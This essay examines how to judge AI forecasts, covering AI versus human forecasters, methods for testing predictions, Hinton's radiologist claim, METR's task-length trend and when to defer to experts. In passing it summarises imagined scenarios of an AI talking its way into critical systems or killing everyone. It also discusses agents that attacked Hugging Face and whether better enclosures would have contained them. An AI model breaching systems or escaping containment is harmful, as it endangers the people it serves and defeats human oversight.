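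Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* comparison of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market, as evidence that people can do better. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI system had dropped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by less than 0.01 under the Brier score, and their penalty under the logarithmic score would have been infinite if they had been wrong.

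Comparing AI systems with live human opponents avoids the frozen baseline. Metaculus asks its best human forecasters and the best AI systems the same questions, and Good Judgment noted in its reply that the humans had always won by a large margin. But Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November, AI forecasters equaled or beat the best people on traditional questions. His evidence includes the Metaculus Cup, where AI systems compete directly with people. AI systems are therefore now about as good as the best people on short-range questions of the usual kind.

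AI systems' forecasting skill may not carry over to other kinds of questions. Alexander is mostly concerned with conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. These matter more to policymakers than ordinary forecasts, and LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress are conditional too. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions and sometimes seemed to misunderstand them. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

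Conditional forecasts can also mislead even when they are accurate. If a bad economy helps the opposition win an election, a poor economy will tend to follow an opposition victory even if the new government does no harm. A policymaker wants to know what effect the new government would have, but no one can rerun history with a different winner to find out. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. This lets them check causal forecasts, but only forecasts about the game.

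AI progress is another hard subject for AI forecasters. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 both the top human and the top AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved one in September, which gave those forecasts a Brier score of 0.90. AI systems with excellent records on other subjects had underestimated AI progress, as superforecasters had before them.

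Nobody has tested AI forecasters on long-range questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, describes asking one whether an ambitious project would halve the frequency of colds by 2040. In five minutes, for $8, it produced a forecast with detailed reasons and 212 sources. Checking the forecast properly would mean waiting until 2040, so Alexander started by comparing it with another forecaster's answer. If both forecasters are AI systems that learned from much of the same text, they could easily agree and both be wrong.

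## How to examine the reasons behind a prediction

When no track record applies, a reader has to judge a forecast by its reasons. Armstrong and Sotala set out a way to do this in their 2012 paper, and it doesn't depend on the spreadsheet they misread. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the method to five well-known cases, from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, to Ray Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They found that experts were generally overconfident, that models did better than expert judgment, and that all kinds of predictions should be made with more uncertainty.

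The reader first restates the claim so that it can be checked, then identifies its basis, which may be only the speaker's authority. Next, the reader looks for unstated assumptions and checks whether the argument still holds when facts it leaves out are changed. Finally, the reader asks whether the argument would be convincing if someone else had made it.

### Making the claim checkable

Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction as anything that narrows down what we should expect to happen. This includes dates and conditional claims, such as Robin Hanson's 1994 claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 can be checked as stated, but to check Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040, someone must first read his paper closely enough to find out what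 would count as one.

Philosophical arguments take more work to examine. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds argued that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible situation. This is compatible with a program that outperforms every person in every situation that people will ever meet, so his argument doesn't rule out superhuman AI and is almost no use for predicting the future.

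Readers can easily cheat at this step by choosing a mild version of a prediction they like and an extreme version of one they dislike. Armstrong and Sotala recommend looking for the most reasonable version that evidence could disprove, and they accept that the person who made the prediction may not agree with that version.

### Identifying the basis

Armstrong and Sotala sort the reasons behind predictions into a few types. The table's last column adds what a reader can do with each type.

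| Basis | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Calculating a planet's position from gravity | Whether the facts and the theory are right |
| Trend | Moore's law: the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years | Whether whatever drives the trend will last |
| Comparison with past cases | Many computing technologies have improved exponentially, so AI will too | Whether AI belongs with those cases |
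| Philosophical argument | No formal system can do what a mind does | Whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows |
| Authority alone | "I've worked in this field for years, and I think it will take twenty more" | Only the speaker's record, knowledge and interests |

They divide authority into expert and non-expert, and count people distinguished in some other subject as non-experts. They thought that chief executives, historians, physicists and mathematicians would generally be no more accurate about AI than anyone else. This now looks too harsh on the heads of AI companies, given how well their forecasts did in Todd's comparison.

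Most predictions rest on several types of reasons. Kurzweil, for example, argues for a coming "Singularity" by grouping AI with biological evolution and earlier technologies, building a causal model on that comparison, and feeding Moore's law into the model. A reader also has to trust him that the grouping makes sense. Separating these parts lets the reader check Moore's law without trusting Kurzweil about anything else.

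In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor find only three ways a forecaster could convince a skeptic that a particular probability is right. The forecaster can use past frequencies, as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. She can deduce the probability from a theory. Or she can offer her personal judgment and ask people to trust it.

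Frequencies and theory can together support predictions about events that have never happened, such as an asteroid wiping out humanity. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic one should occur.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction from AI rest only on personal judgment. There are no past cases to count. The nearest thing to a theory is that human-level AI would need about as much computing as people estimate the human brain does. Even if this were right, we still wouldn't know whether people would lose control of such an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the reasons participants gave in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some imagined an AI that talks its way into critical systems, or one that accidentally kills everyone by cooling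 the planet to make its computers run faster. Others thought an AI might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", though they see nothing wrong with the speculation itself.

One reply is that estimating a probability from past frequencies also takes judgment, because someone has to choose the reference class. An insurer could group a 40-year-old who drives a sports car in a quiet town with other 40-year-old drivers, with sports-car owners or with people who live in quiet towns. Each class has its own accident rate, and the insurer has to judge which one to use. Philip Tetlock makes the same point about whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. A forecaster could have treated that as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan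 and Kapoor quote this example and concede that there is never a clearly correct class. If the need for judgment disqualified a probability, it would also disqualify superforecasters' estimates about politics, which have been fairly accurate.

They answer that the difference is one of degree, and the numbers support them. They suggest that the choice of past data might move an estimate of a driver's accident risk by 20%. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 anywhere from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. So their reply counts against the claim that extinction estimates rest on something entirely different from ordinary forecasts, but it doesn't make those estimates anywhere near as reliable. It is worth asking a forecaster who gives such a number which past cases she had in mind and how much the number would change if she had picked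 others.

### Finding the hidden assumptions and testing the argument

Two experts can argue for years without answering each other because each relies on an unstated assumption. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that machines can't match human minds. Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true sentence that the system can't prove. Lucas thought that people can see the truth of such sentences and machines can't. But nobody has written down a sentence of this kind for a human being, and people often hold inconsistent beliefs and can still reason. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that Lucas was assuming that a real program on a real computer would behave more like an ideal logical system than like a person. He may have been right, but that is a much narrower question than whether AI is possible.

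One recommendation is to stop examining the reasons behind a prediction once both sides agree that they have found the source of their disagreement, since anyone can keep adding qualifications until a simple prediction fills a hundred pages.

Listing the assumptions usually makes the conclusion less certain. If an argument needs four steps, and each has an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or 41%. This calculation can mislead, because a critic can make an argument he dislikes look unlikely by splitting it into twenty steps, and a prediction can come true in a way its author never thought of.

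Armstrong and Sotala invented a test for trends and historical comparisons, whose assumptions are harder to see. In this test, which they call a counterfactual resiliency check, the reader imagines that something the model leaves out had gone a little differently in history, and asks whether the model would still have worked. They apply it to Hanson's prediction of another technological revolution, which he derived from the dates of earlier ones. Suppose the Industrial Revolution needed Protestantism, and Protestantism was a fluke that depended on Martin Luther. Then the Industrial Revolution could easily have come much later or not at all, and its date is a poor basis for predicting the next revolution. This doesn't refute Hanson, but anyone who accepts his model has to believe either that something like Protestantism was bound to happen or that the Industrial Revolution didn't need it.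 Moore's law did better on the test, because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe.

For the last step, Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that the prediction came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. They meant this for predictions by non-experts, whose weak premises the reader has no reason to excuse. It is also useful with experts, because it shows how much of the reader's confidence comes from the expert's name. If "AI will arrive in twenty years" sounds plausible from a famous researcher but silly from an archbishop, the sentence contains hardly any argument.

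### Steady work and new ideas

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", progress that comes from plenty of work and money, from "insight", progress that has to wait for a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take if they aren't working on it themselves, and video games tend to come out late but not extremely late. Moore's law may be the extreme case, in which the work of huge numbers of engineers averages out to a smooth curve.

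Insight is much harder to predict. A 2012 paper asked how anyone could estimate when the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then over 150 years old, would be proved. The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. Mathematicians at least knew what they were trying to prove, but if human-level AI needs a new idea, nobody knows what that idea is.

Armstrong and Sotala reject the idea that we should prefer predictions that assume grind, because anyone making such a prediction first has to show that no new idea is necessary, and many don't. A common argument in their collection was that AI would arrive once computers could do as many operations per second as a brain, which ignores the need to work out what the operations should be. They thought one of the few exceptions was the plan to scan a human brain in detail and simulate it, which would take an enormous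 amount of work but might need no theory of intelligence.

The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a smooth trend can contain many new ideas. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going by switching to new technologies whenever an old one reached its limits. Something similar seems to have happened in AI. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip credits the recent acceleration to reasoning models, which developers trained to work through a problem step by step, and says that such breakthroughs are hard to anticipate. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have missed the breakthrough and underestimated the pace of improvement, but she would still have been right that AI would keep improving.

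### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years.

Hinton was making a forecast and giving advice. He forecast that deep learning would outperform radiologists by 2021, which is still vague, because "outperform" could mean spotting pneumonia on a chest X-ray or doing everything a radiologist does. The advice only makes sense if hospitals would soon need far fewer radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger grades the prediction as missed, based on whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. This is a fair test of the advice, but it replaces Hinton's claim about performance with one about employment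 that he didn't state.

In the quoted words, Hinton gives no reason for his prediction except that it is obvious. He may have been thinking of a trend, since neural networks had been rapidly getting better at recognizing images, but his listeners had to take the conclusion on his authority. He was an expert on neural networks but had no particular expertise in how hospitals decide whom to employ.

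To get from the forecast to the advice, one has to assume at least the following:

1. Software that beats radiologists in tests also does so in ordinary hospitals, including on rare diseases and poor images.
2. Interpreting images is nearly all of a radiologist's job.
3. Regulators, insurers and patients will accept a result that no doctor has checked.
4. The number of scans won't grow enough to keep the radiologists busy anyway.
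5. All this happens early in the careers of people who start training now. In the United States, that training takes about five years after medical school.

How many radiologists hospitals need depends heavily on the number of scans. Suppose AI cuts the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 30%, while the number of scans grows by 4% a year. After ten years there are 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48 times as many scans, so hospitals need 0.7 × 1.48 ≈ 1.04 times as much of radiologists' time as before, and therefore slightly more radiologists.

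The number of US radiologists has grown since Hinton's remark. AI Forecast Ledger cites counts of 30,723 in 2014 and 36,024 in 2023, a rise of 17%, and a projection that the number will grow by another 26% by 2055 without ending the shortage. This growth is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost everyone who qualified by 2021 had started training by 2016, so the number could have risen for several years even if every hospital had taken Hinton's advice. Pay and vacancies are more informative. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reports that the average US radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, and hospitals would be unlikely to pay that much if AI were making radiologists unnecessary. *Addressing Radiology’s Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) still described a shortage of radiologists and rapidly growing numbers of scans in November 2026.

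Some of the evidence that people cite against Hinton doesn't bear on his prediction, which was about the doctors who interpret medical images. For example, Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, report that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists, the people who take the images, than one would expect for its size. O'Donnell and Jones also worry that AI may be taking over the routine work on which beginners used to learn. If so, AI could change a profession a good deal while the number of people in it keeps rising.

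AI has taken over parts of radiologists' work. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, writes that AI systems now help to detect abnormalities, measure tumors and decide which scans are urgent, and that some can draft an interpretation. Wu thinks radiologists still need thorough training because nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. So Hinton was partly right about the direction of the technology, but he set the date too early and was wrong about what hospitals would do.

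Hinton's forecast about how well neural networks would read scans doesn't depend on how many scans doctors order or who is liable for a missed tumor. His advice to stop training radiologists depends on both, so it fails if we change those facts, which he left out. Imagining a different speaker also helps separate the forecast from the advice. If a hospital manager had said in 2016 that neural networks would soon beat doctors at reading scans, most people would have asked how she knew. If she had said that hospitals would keep hiring radiologists regardless, she would have deserved more attention than Hinton.

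People who conclude from this episode that AI doesn't take jobs are also assuming that AI won't become far more capable. An economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes thinks most jobs are reasonably safe as long as AI doesn't make a "quantum leap" to something like artificial general intelligence, and we can't tell from radiology whether it will.

### METR's trend in task length

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that some people take METR's chart of time horizons as proof that artificial general intelligence is close, while others take it as a sign of the apocalypse. It also reports that chief executives have changed strategy in response to the chart, because AI might come to replace whole departments.

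What METR measures is definite enough to check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals to do most of its tasks, runs each model on every task six times, and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^b),

where L is the time that people need for the task, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, the probability is 50%. This doesn't mean that each task of that length is a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

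The basis of the forecast is a trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR's researchers, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that continues, AI agents will be able to do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks in less than a decade. Solving the earlier doubling formula, H = H₀ × 2^(t/d), for time gives

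t = d × log₂(H/H₀),

where H₀ is the horizon now, H is the one we are waiting for, and d is the doubling time.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Reaching a target of one working month, or 167 hours, from there takes log₂(13.9) = 3.8 doublings. That is about 27 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 15 months if it doubles every four, the faster pace METR has seen since 2024. But the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The last row of the table starts from METR's horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success for the Mythos preview.

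| Starting horizon | One working month if it doubles every seven months | One working month if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (February 2026, 50% success) | End of 2028 | October 2027 |
| 12 hours (February 2026, 50% success) | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| 66 hours (February 2026, 50% success) | November 2026 | July 2026 |
| 3.1 hours (April 2026, 80% success) | August 2029 | March 2028 |

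If the 66-hour figure was right, AI has already passed the target. METR couldn't have told whether it had. It warned in May 2026 that its tasks don't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Because the growth is exponential, such errors change the forecast less than one might expect. If every measurement is ten times too high, the true trend is only log₂(10) = 3.3 doublings behind, which delays any milestone by 23 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster one. An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead one looks. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was much too low.

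So the arithmetic is simple and fairly robust. Getting from it to any effect on the world takes several more assumptions.

**The time a person needs for a task is only a rough measure of how hard it is for AI.** *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that those that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than those that take half an hour. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progress from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The human times for long tasks are often guesses. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in these times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling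 time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

**The pace continues.** METR has no theory of why the horizon grows exponentially. It chose an exponential curve because it fits the data better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A curve that levels off would also fit the early part of the trend, but nobody can estimate where it would do so until growth slows. To apply the altered-history test, suppose investors had lost interest in AI in 2023, or nobody had thought of reasoning models. The horizon would probably have grown more slowly, so the trend depends on money and ideas that don't appear in the formula.

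The pace could also increase if AI speeds up AI research, as Lifland and colleagues expect. They rely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can repeat the analysis of time horizons, as ErnestScribbler did, so it would be just as good whoever had written it. But they mostly have to trust METR about the acceleration at Anthropic.

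**METR's tasks may not resemble real software work.** METR says its tasks are self-contained, with a clear goal that a computer can check. They are more like work given to a new hire than what an experienced employee does in a familiar code base. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that in the original data no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models date from early 2025 or before, but the gap between clean and messy work seems to have lasted. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR's 80% horizon with data on how the same models do in real work at OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI, which he put at about 12 minutes, and 41 times as long as the one at Google, which he put at about 9 minutes.

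This is the most serious evidence against reading the chart literally, though the size of the gap may be misleading. Naam didn't have METR's measurements for these models and inferred them from a general index of capabilities. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a fifth of even the shortest requests at a company are impossible or leave out necessary information, no model can reach 80% on them, so the horizon is close to zero.

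METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons. The data for these areas were less solid. Horizons can also differ between sets of machine-learning tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, and finds that horizons double about every five months.

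Work that calls for judgment is harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in much of mathematics and programming. Training one to choose a good research question is harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

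Some predictions, like Hinton's advice on radiologists, assume that a system that can do the tasks in a job can do the job. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. A programmer also has to find out what a customer wants, persuade colleagues and answer for mistakes, but METR's tasks include none of this.

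**Firms will use what AI can do, and the world will change as a result.** A company may not trust a system that fails half the time on month-long projects, especially if checking the work takes a week. The table puts the same milestone ten to sixteen months later at 80% success, and many employers would want a higher rate than that. Even widespread use could lead to layoffs, to cheaper software and more programmers, or to something in between, depending on how much more software people buy when the price falls. A forecast of catastrophe needs different premises, about what goals AI systems will have and whether people will be able to stop them, and METR's chart has no data on either.

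## Whether a good argument makes credentials irrelevant

A reader who can check all the reasons behind a prediction may not need to know who made it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for over twenty years, stated this as a general principle in a post of December 14, 2007, which readers of his site discussed again in *[SEQ RERUN] Argument Screens Off Authority*. He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record who each say something surprising about rocks. If we know nothing else, we should believe the geologist. But if both then write out full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist has at most a small advantage.

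Credentials don't make the quality of an argument irrelevant. If one person argues carefully and another's argument has several unsupported steps, their claims aren't equally plausible just because the two are equally qualified.

Yudkowsky explains the difference by what causes what. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favor, and experts believe the claims because they have seen the arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that a good argument exists somewhere, and a reader who already has the argument doesn't need the sign:

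P(claim | argument, expert agrees) = P(claim | argument).

Once we know how good the argument is, learning that the expert agrees doesn't change the probability of the claim. This is called conditional independence, and the argument "screens off" the expert's agreement. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, takes the idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. One fact screens off another if the second is evidence by itself but adds nothing once we know the first. For example, a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene are evidence of guilt because they show that she was there, so they add nothing if we already know that she was there during the crime.

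### An invented example

Suppose a machine-learning researcher argues that AI will be able to run a small online shop without help by the end of next year. All the numbers in this example are made up. A reader initially gives the claim a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1. Claims of this kind have a strong argument behind them 80% of the time if they are true and 20% of the time if they are false. The researcher agrees with 90% of strong arguments and 30% of weak ones, whether or not the conclusion is true. A reader who can only partly follow the arguments finds 80% of the strong ones and 40% of the weak ones convincing.

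| What the reader knows | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The expert agrees | 1.9 to 1 | 65% |
| The argument is strong (she has checked all of it) | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The argument is strong (she has checked all of it), and the expert agrees | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The argument seems convincing (she can partly follow it) | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| The argument seems convincing (she can partly follow it), and the expert agrees | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |

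The expert agrees with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 if the claim is true and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 if it is false, a ratio of about 1.9. When the reader has checked the whole argument, the expert's 0.9 cancels and the odds are (0.8 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9) = 4. A reader who multiplied 4 by 1.9 would count the same argument twice and arrive at 88%.

When she can only partly follow the argument, the odds are

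(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.60/0.24 = 2.5.

Now the expert's agreement raises her probability from 60% to 71%, because it tells her something about the argument that she couldn't see for herself. With these numbers, the expert's word is better evidence than her own reading. So Yudkowsky's principle is correct, but it applies fully only when the reader can judge the whole argument and the expert knows nothing relevant beyond it.

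### Steps the reader can't check

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into exoteric ones, which an outsider may be able to check, and esoteric ones, which belong to the specialty. In the forecast from METR's trend, the doubling arithmetic is exoteric. Whether a model did well on a test because it had seen similar problems in training is esoteric for most people. Goldman calls a reader's justification "direct" if she has good reason to believe the premises and to think they support the conclusion. She usually lacks direct justification when the premises are esoteric, especially if another expert disputes them.

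A layperson may also be wrong about whether she has checked an argument properly. The philosopher David Christensen imagines someone who solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs most people's reasoning. He thinks she now has evidence against her answer. Weatherson finds this surprising, because she still has the premises and they still prove the answer. The proof is valid, but that doesn't help a person who can't tell whether she reasoned soundly. Similarly, a layperson reading about machine learning knows that people with her training often misjudge technical arguments, which seems a good reason to keep giving some weight to what experts think.

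Goldman also allows for indirect justification, in which the reader infers from how two experts argue which of them knows more. Suppose one expert answers every point her rival makes, while the rival never answers hers. The reader can't tell whether the answers are correct, but greater knowledge would explain the pattern. Goldman thinks quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. Written exchanges are therefore probably better than live debates for judging who knows more.

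A reader could try this on Hinton and LeCun. LeCun said the agents that attacked Hugging Face did exactly what their operators had asked. That doesn't answer Hinton's worry about subgoals, because Hinton's argument doesn't require the agents to disobey. LeCun also said the enclosures were badly designed, which partly answers the worry, since better ones might have contained the agents. The reader could then check whether Hinton has a reply to that. The reader can follow the exchange this far without knowing about neural networks, but can't learn from it whether better enclosures would hold a much more capable system.

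### What experts know and leave out

Yudkowsky admits that readers can never completely stop relying on authority. Good authorities are more likely to know about any evidence against a claim, and it may take thirty years of experience to judge how strong a step in an argument is. He would trust E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote about probability theory, slightly more than himself if they both made the same statement about probability. But he thinks a strong argument easily outweighs this advantage. He once found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, and the algebra was enough to prove it despite Jaynes's authority.

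Tacit knowledge, or skill that people can't put into words, may be a bigger problem than he allows. Kearl's *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence* describes cases in which two people with the same evidence seem justified in drawing different conclusions only because they differ in competence. An engineer who has trained many models might sense that a test score is too good to be true before she can say what went wrong. A layperson could read a written record of everything she had seen and have no reason to be suspicious.

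This matters most when the expert disagrees. In the invented example, suppose the expert still agrees with 90% of strong arguments, but tacit knowledge helps her spot some of the misleading ones. She agrees with 95% of the strong arguments whose conclusions are true and 70% of those whose conclusions are false. The reader has checked the argument completely and found it strong, so the odds that its conclusion is true start at 4 to 1, or 80%. They rise to 4 × 0.95/0.70 = 5.4, or 84%, if the expert agrees, and fall to 4 × 0.05/0.30 = 0.67, or 40%, if she disagrees. A reader who finds an argument convincing should therefore give more attention to experts who have studied it and rejected it than to experts who agree with it.

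The value of an expert's tacit skill depends on how they got it. Engineers soon find out whether a model works, so experience has corrected their hunches about models many times, but no one can yet check their hunches about 2050 against what happened.

An argument can also leave out something that nobody has thought of yet. In the early 2000s, some writers argued that AI would have a fast "take-off", going from roughly human abilities to vastly greater ones very quickly. The post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that it was unreasonable to be very confident of this at the time, because the arguments had significant gaps. Other writers later published arguments for a slower take-off, and a number of people became much more sympathetic to that view. A reader in 2005 could have checked every step of the original arguments without finding a mistake, because the problem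 was what they left out.

Sometimes the argument a person gives isn't what convinced them. *The problem of graceful deference* gives an example from its writer, who was working on decision theory in about 2016. When asked why, the writer gave a chain of reasons leading from decision theory to ways of setting an AI's values, but now wishes they had said it was mainly because Yudkowsky had been working on it. Anyone who treated the writer as a second expert who had independently found the argument convincing would have been counting Yudkowsky's opinion twice.

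### Arguments chosen because they persuade

Most arguments about AI reach the public through editors, publicists and social media, which favor the ones that sound convincing. In the invented example, the reader found 40% of weak arguments convincing. Suppose someone has only weak arguments for a claim, tries out ten of them, and publishes whichever sounds best. If each has an independent 40% chance of convincing the reader, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or over 99%. The reader is then almost as likely to see a convincing argument for a false claim as for a true one, so being convinced gives her almost no evidence that the claim is true.

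Alexander (2019), in *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, recalls reading *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, when he was young and thinking it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which did too. Reading other pseudohistorians finally helped, because some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky but their theories contradicted each other, so they couldn't all be right. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He reasons that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, he should ignore how convincing they sound, so he now accepts what the professors say even when he can't answer an argument against them.

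He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he is glad that some people never learn this kind of helplessness, because they are the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. His solution would be hard to apply to AI, because he could fall back on historians who broadly agree, while no profession plays that role for forecasts of AI's impact.

His experience does suggest a test, though. A reader could read the best case that AI will soon transform the economy and the best case that it won't, each written by someone who believes it. If she always agrees with whichever she read last, she should stop relying on her impression of the arguments.

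### Huemer's case for deferring

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, argues that ordinary people who think through controversial questions for themselves, as teachers often tell students to do, would usually form more accurate beliefs by accepting what most experts think or, if the experts disagree, by suspending judgment. If you could use only one of two instruments, and one was right 80% of the time and the other 60%, you would choose the first, even if the second was your own eyes.

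When experts agree, a layperson who assesses the arguments and reaches the same conclusion has gained nothing. If she reaches a different conclusion, she is probably wrong, and if she can't decide, she has probably missed a chance to believe something true. When experts disagree, people who know more than she does have failed to settle the question, so she is unlikely to be reliable either.

Huemer also challenges teachers of critical thinking with the example of a student who has passed a course in the subject, thoroughly studies whether there are moral facts, and tells his professor his conclusion. The professor presumably wouldn't adopt the view just because the student holds it. But if the student's method isn't reliable enough for the professor to trust, it is hard to see why the student should trust it.

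Assessing the arguments as well as consulting the experts might add little, as the example of the two instruments shows. If their errors are independent and both answers were equally likely to begin with, the better instrument's answer remains more likely even when the worse one disagrees. Your confidence in that answer rises from 80% to 86% when they agree and falls to 73% when they don't. Your expected Brier score improves only from 0.160 to 0.156. Huemer thinks the gain isn't worth the risk, because people tend to give their own impressions too much weight.

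The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's principle would avoid this risk. She holds that an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons for believing something rather than adding to them, according to *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. This is the reverse of Yudkowsky's principle. In the invented example, a reader who could only partly follow the argument would ignore her own impression and stay at 65%, although using both kinds of evidence correctly would take her to 71%. Zagzebski's rule therefore discards information, but it may be better for people who can't resist overrating their own judgment.

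Huemer's case depends on experts having a real advantage, like the gap between 80% and 60%. Doctors surely have one in diagnosing illness, his own example. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices', and that experts have much the same biases. That claim seems too strong for AI, since the experts in the 2022 tournament clearly beat educated members of the public on the questions that have resolved. A layperson who expects to outguess them about next year's systems is probably making the mistake Huemer describes.

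Experts' advantage is less clear on long-run questions. Huemer makes an exception when experts are more biased than ordinary people or haven't seriously tried to assess the arguments. Few of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had thought extensively about smarter-than-human AI, so a layperson who has spent months reading both sides may have done more to assess the arguments than many of the experts she is supposed to defer to.

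Vaidya objects in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking* that critical thinking is valuable for more than its reliability, because it also helps people form what he calls a critical identity. That may be a good reason to teach it, but not to expect better forecasts from it.

### Experts outside their own field

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Researchers tested these claims and found that the doses did neither. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for experts like Pauling, who pass judgment in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills to interpret it.

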